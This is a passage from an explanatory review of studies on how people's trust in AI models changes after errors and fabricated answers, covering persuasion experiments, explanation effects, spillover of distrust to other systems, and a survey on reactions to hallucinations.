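| Final question | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Model always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
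| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant had right and was sure about | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| One the participant had right and was sure about | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, people who had just heard four wrong arguments from the model were not significantly harder to persuade than people who had heard four right ones. They did notice some of the errors. On the earlier questions, where they were more confident, they accepted true claims more often than false ones, and in the second experiment they rated the always-wrong model as more often mistaken. But they didn't rely on it less in the last conversation.

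People who got feedback did learn, but when they were unsure of their own answer, 61% still followed a model that had been wrong four times out of four. This may be rational. Suppose someone's initial belief about the model's accuracy is Beta(9, 1), which averages 90%. Four errors lower the average to 9 / 14, or 64%, so the model might still seem slightly more reliable than the person's own guess. The problem is the high starting trust. Trust was high from the first conversation and mostly fell when the model turned out to be wrong, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and gain trust in a helpful model.

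A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, and everyone received feedback. Over all five conversations, including those in which the advisor argued for the participant's original answer, people ended up choosing the model's answer 83% of the time and a human advisor's 65% of the time. In the final conversation, 90% followed a model that had always been right and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%. The poorer record reduced reliance on the model by 35 percentage points and on human advisors by 6, but people also relied on the model much more when its record was perfect.

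The participants also had trouble working out why an advisor had been wrong. In the first experiment, they rated "made errors" and "intentionally instructed to argue for an incorrect answer" as about equally likely explanations for the always-wrong model, though only the second was true. A doctor who sees a false X-ray reading may find it similarly hard to tell whether the model misread the image or never received it.

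A model's explanation is of limited help to someone who can't check the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high school graduates to judge AI answers, half of them wrong, to difficult science and math problems. Of the answers people accepted, 41–47% were wrong, depending on the kind of explanation they saw. Accepting answers at random would have given 50%.

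In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a model's full reasoning accepted 76% of correct answers, compared with 61% for people who saw only the answer. Both groups accepted about 53% of wrong answers. These results are more favorable to showing reasoning than the paper's conclusion that written reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. A one-sided argument for the answer raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. Only an explanation that argued both for and against the answer clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers, to about 47%. These differences are uncertain because each group had 25 people, but every group accepted nearly half or more of the wrong answers.

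### From one AI system to another

Distrust can also spread to systems that made no error. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which people used several algorithms for different prediction tasks. When one performed badly, people became less willing to use the other, unrelated algorithms. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites Longoni and colleagues, who found that people generalize from one AI's failure to other AIs more than from one person's failure to other people. They call this algorithmic transference. The paper's own experiments found a similar asymmetry in moral judgments, with people blaming AIs in general for one AI's harmful behavior.

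These experiments show that distrust spreads, but they don't show that it spreads more than it should. Different AI models often share training methods and data, so their failures can be more alike than those of two unrelated people. If a doctor sees one model describe an X-ray it was never given, it is sensible to check whether the hospital's other models do the same, but not to assume that they do. Fabrication rates in Hong and Quan's test with black images ranged from 1% to 99%.

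Trust lost in this way may return slowly. If people update only half as far as Bayes' rule requires, they will underreact to later successes as well as to the original error. Vafa and colleagues also found that a correct answer is less likely than a wrong one to change people's minds, which adds to the delay. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala and colleagues had people bet on whether a system's answers were right. A few confident wrong answers damaged trust, which then recovered very slowly. Most fabrications are also confident, so a doctor's trust could stay low for longer than the later record justifies.

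### Too much reaction or too little

The evidence that people react too little is better than the evidence that they react too much, at least when they judge how often the same system will be right at the same task. Biswas and colleagues had a numerical standard for comparison, and participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues had real money at stake. The studies of spillover to other systems had no measure of how much spillover would have been right. Experiments support the claim that people overreact to easy mistakes, but the effect didn't clearly appear in the bids.

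People can make both mistakes at once, because one is about how much they change a belief and the other is about which beliefs they change. In an earlier example, a single fabrication should have raised the doctor's estimate of the probability that the model often describes missing images from 10% to 87%. If the doctor moved only half that far, the estimate would be about 48%, and the doctor would be too relaxed about the next upload. The doctor might also lose too much confidence in the model's readings of X-rays that did arrive, because the error looked so elementary.

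Any loss of trust also depends on the doctor finding out that the upload failed. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study lost trust when someone told them the correct answer. A doctor who never learns of the failure is like the participants who received no feedback.

### Reactions to invented content

The most direct evidence on hallucination comes from Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe's *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), which surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the respondents, 49% reported that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% reported a significant loss.

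Some users who reported "no change" may not have experienced a hallucination, since only 68% of the users were sure that they had. Others had been skeptical from the start and expected errors, so seeing one gave them no reason to revise their trust. The survey also relied on people's memories and recruited participants through a university, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages may not hold for other users.

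One participant, who hadn't known about hallucinations until the survey showed an example, wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another began to worry about all the texts they had asked a chatbot to summarize. An example from someone else's conversation had made both of them doubt earlier answers that had seemed fine. About 11% of participants described adjusting their trust to the situation. One trusted the information completely if an error was acceptable, and about 70–80% if it had to be correct.

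Ryser and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible but incorrect output, which covers both ordinary factual mistakes and invented files and images, so the survey can't show whether people react differently to the two. The experiments can't show this either, because the researchers didn't vary whether the model had received the data it needed. In Biswas and colleagues' study, a script determined whether the assistant's answers about pictures were right or wrong, and Jones and colleagues told their model which answer to defend. Participants learned whether an answer was correct, and their estimates of the chance of a correct answer combined any doubts about whether the model had the picture, used it and read it correctly.

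An experiment could separate these doubts by showing all participants the same false description of an X-ray. The researchers would tell half of them that the model had misread the X-ray and the other half that it had never received one. They would then ask everyone how accurate they expected the model to be on X-rays it did receive, and record how often each group checked that the X-ray had uploaded before accepting the next reading.
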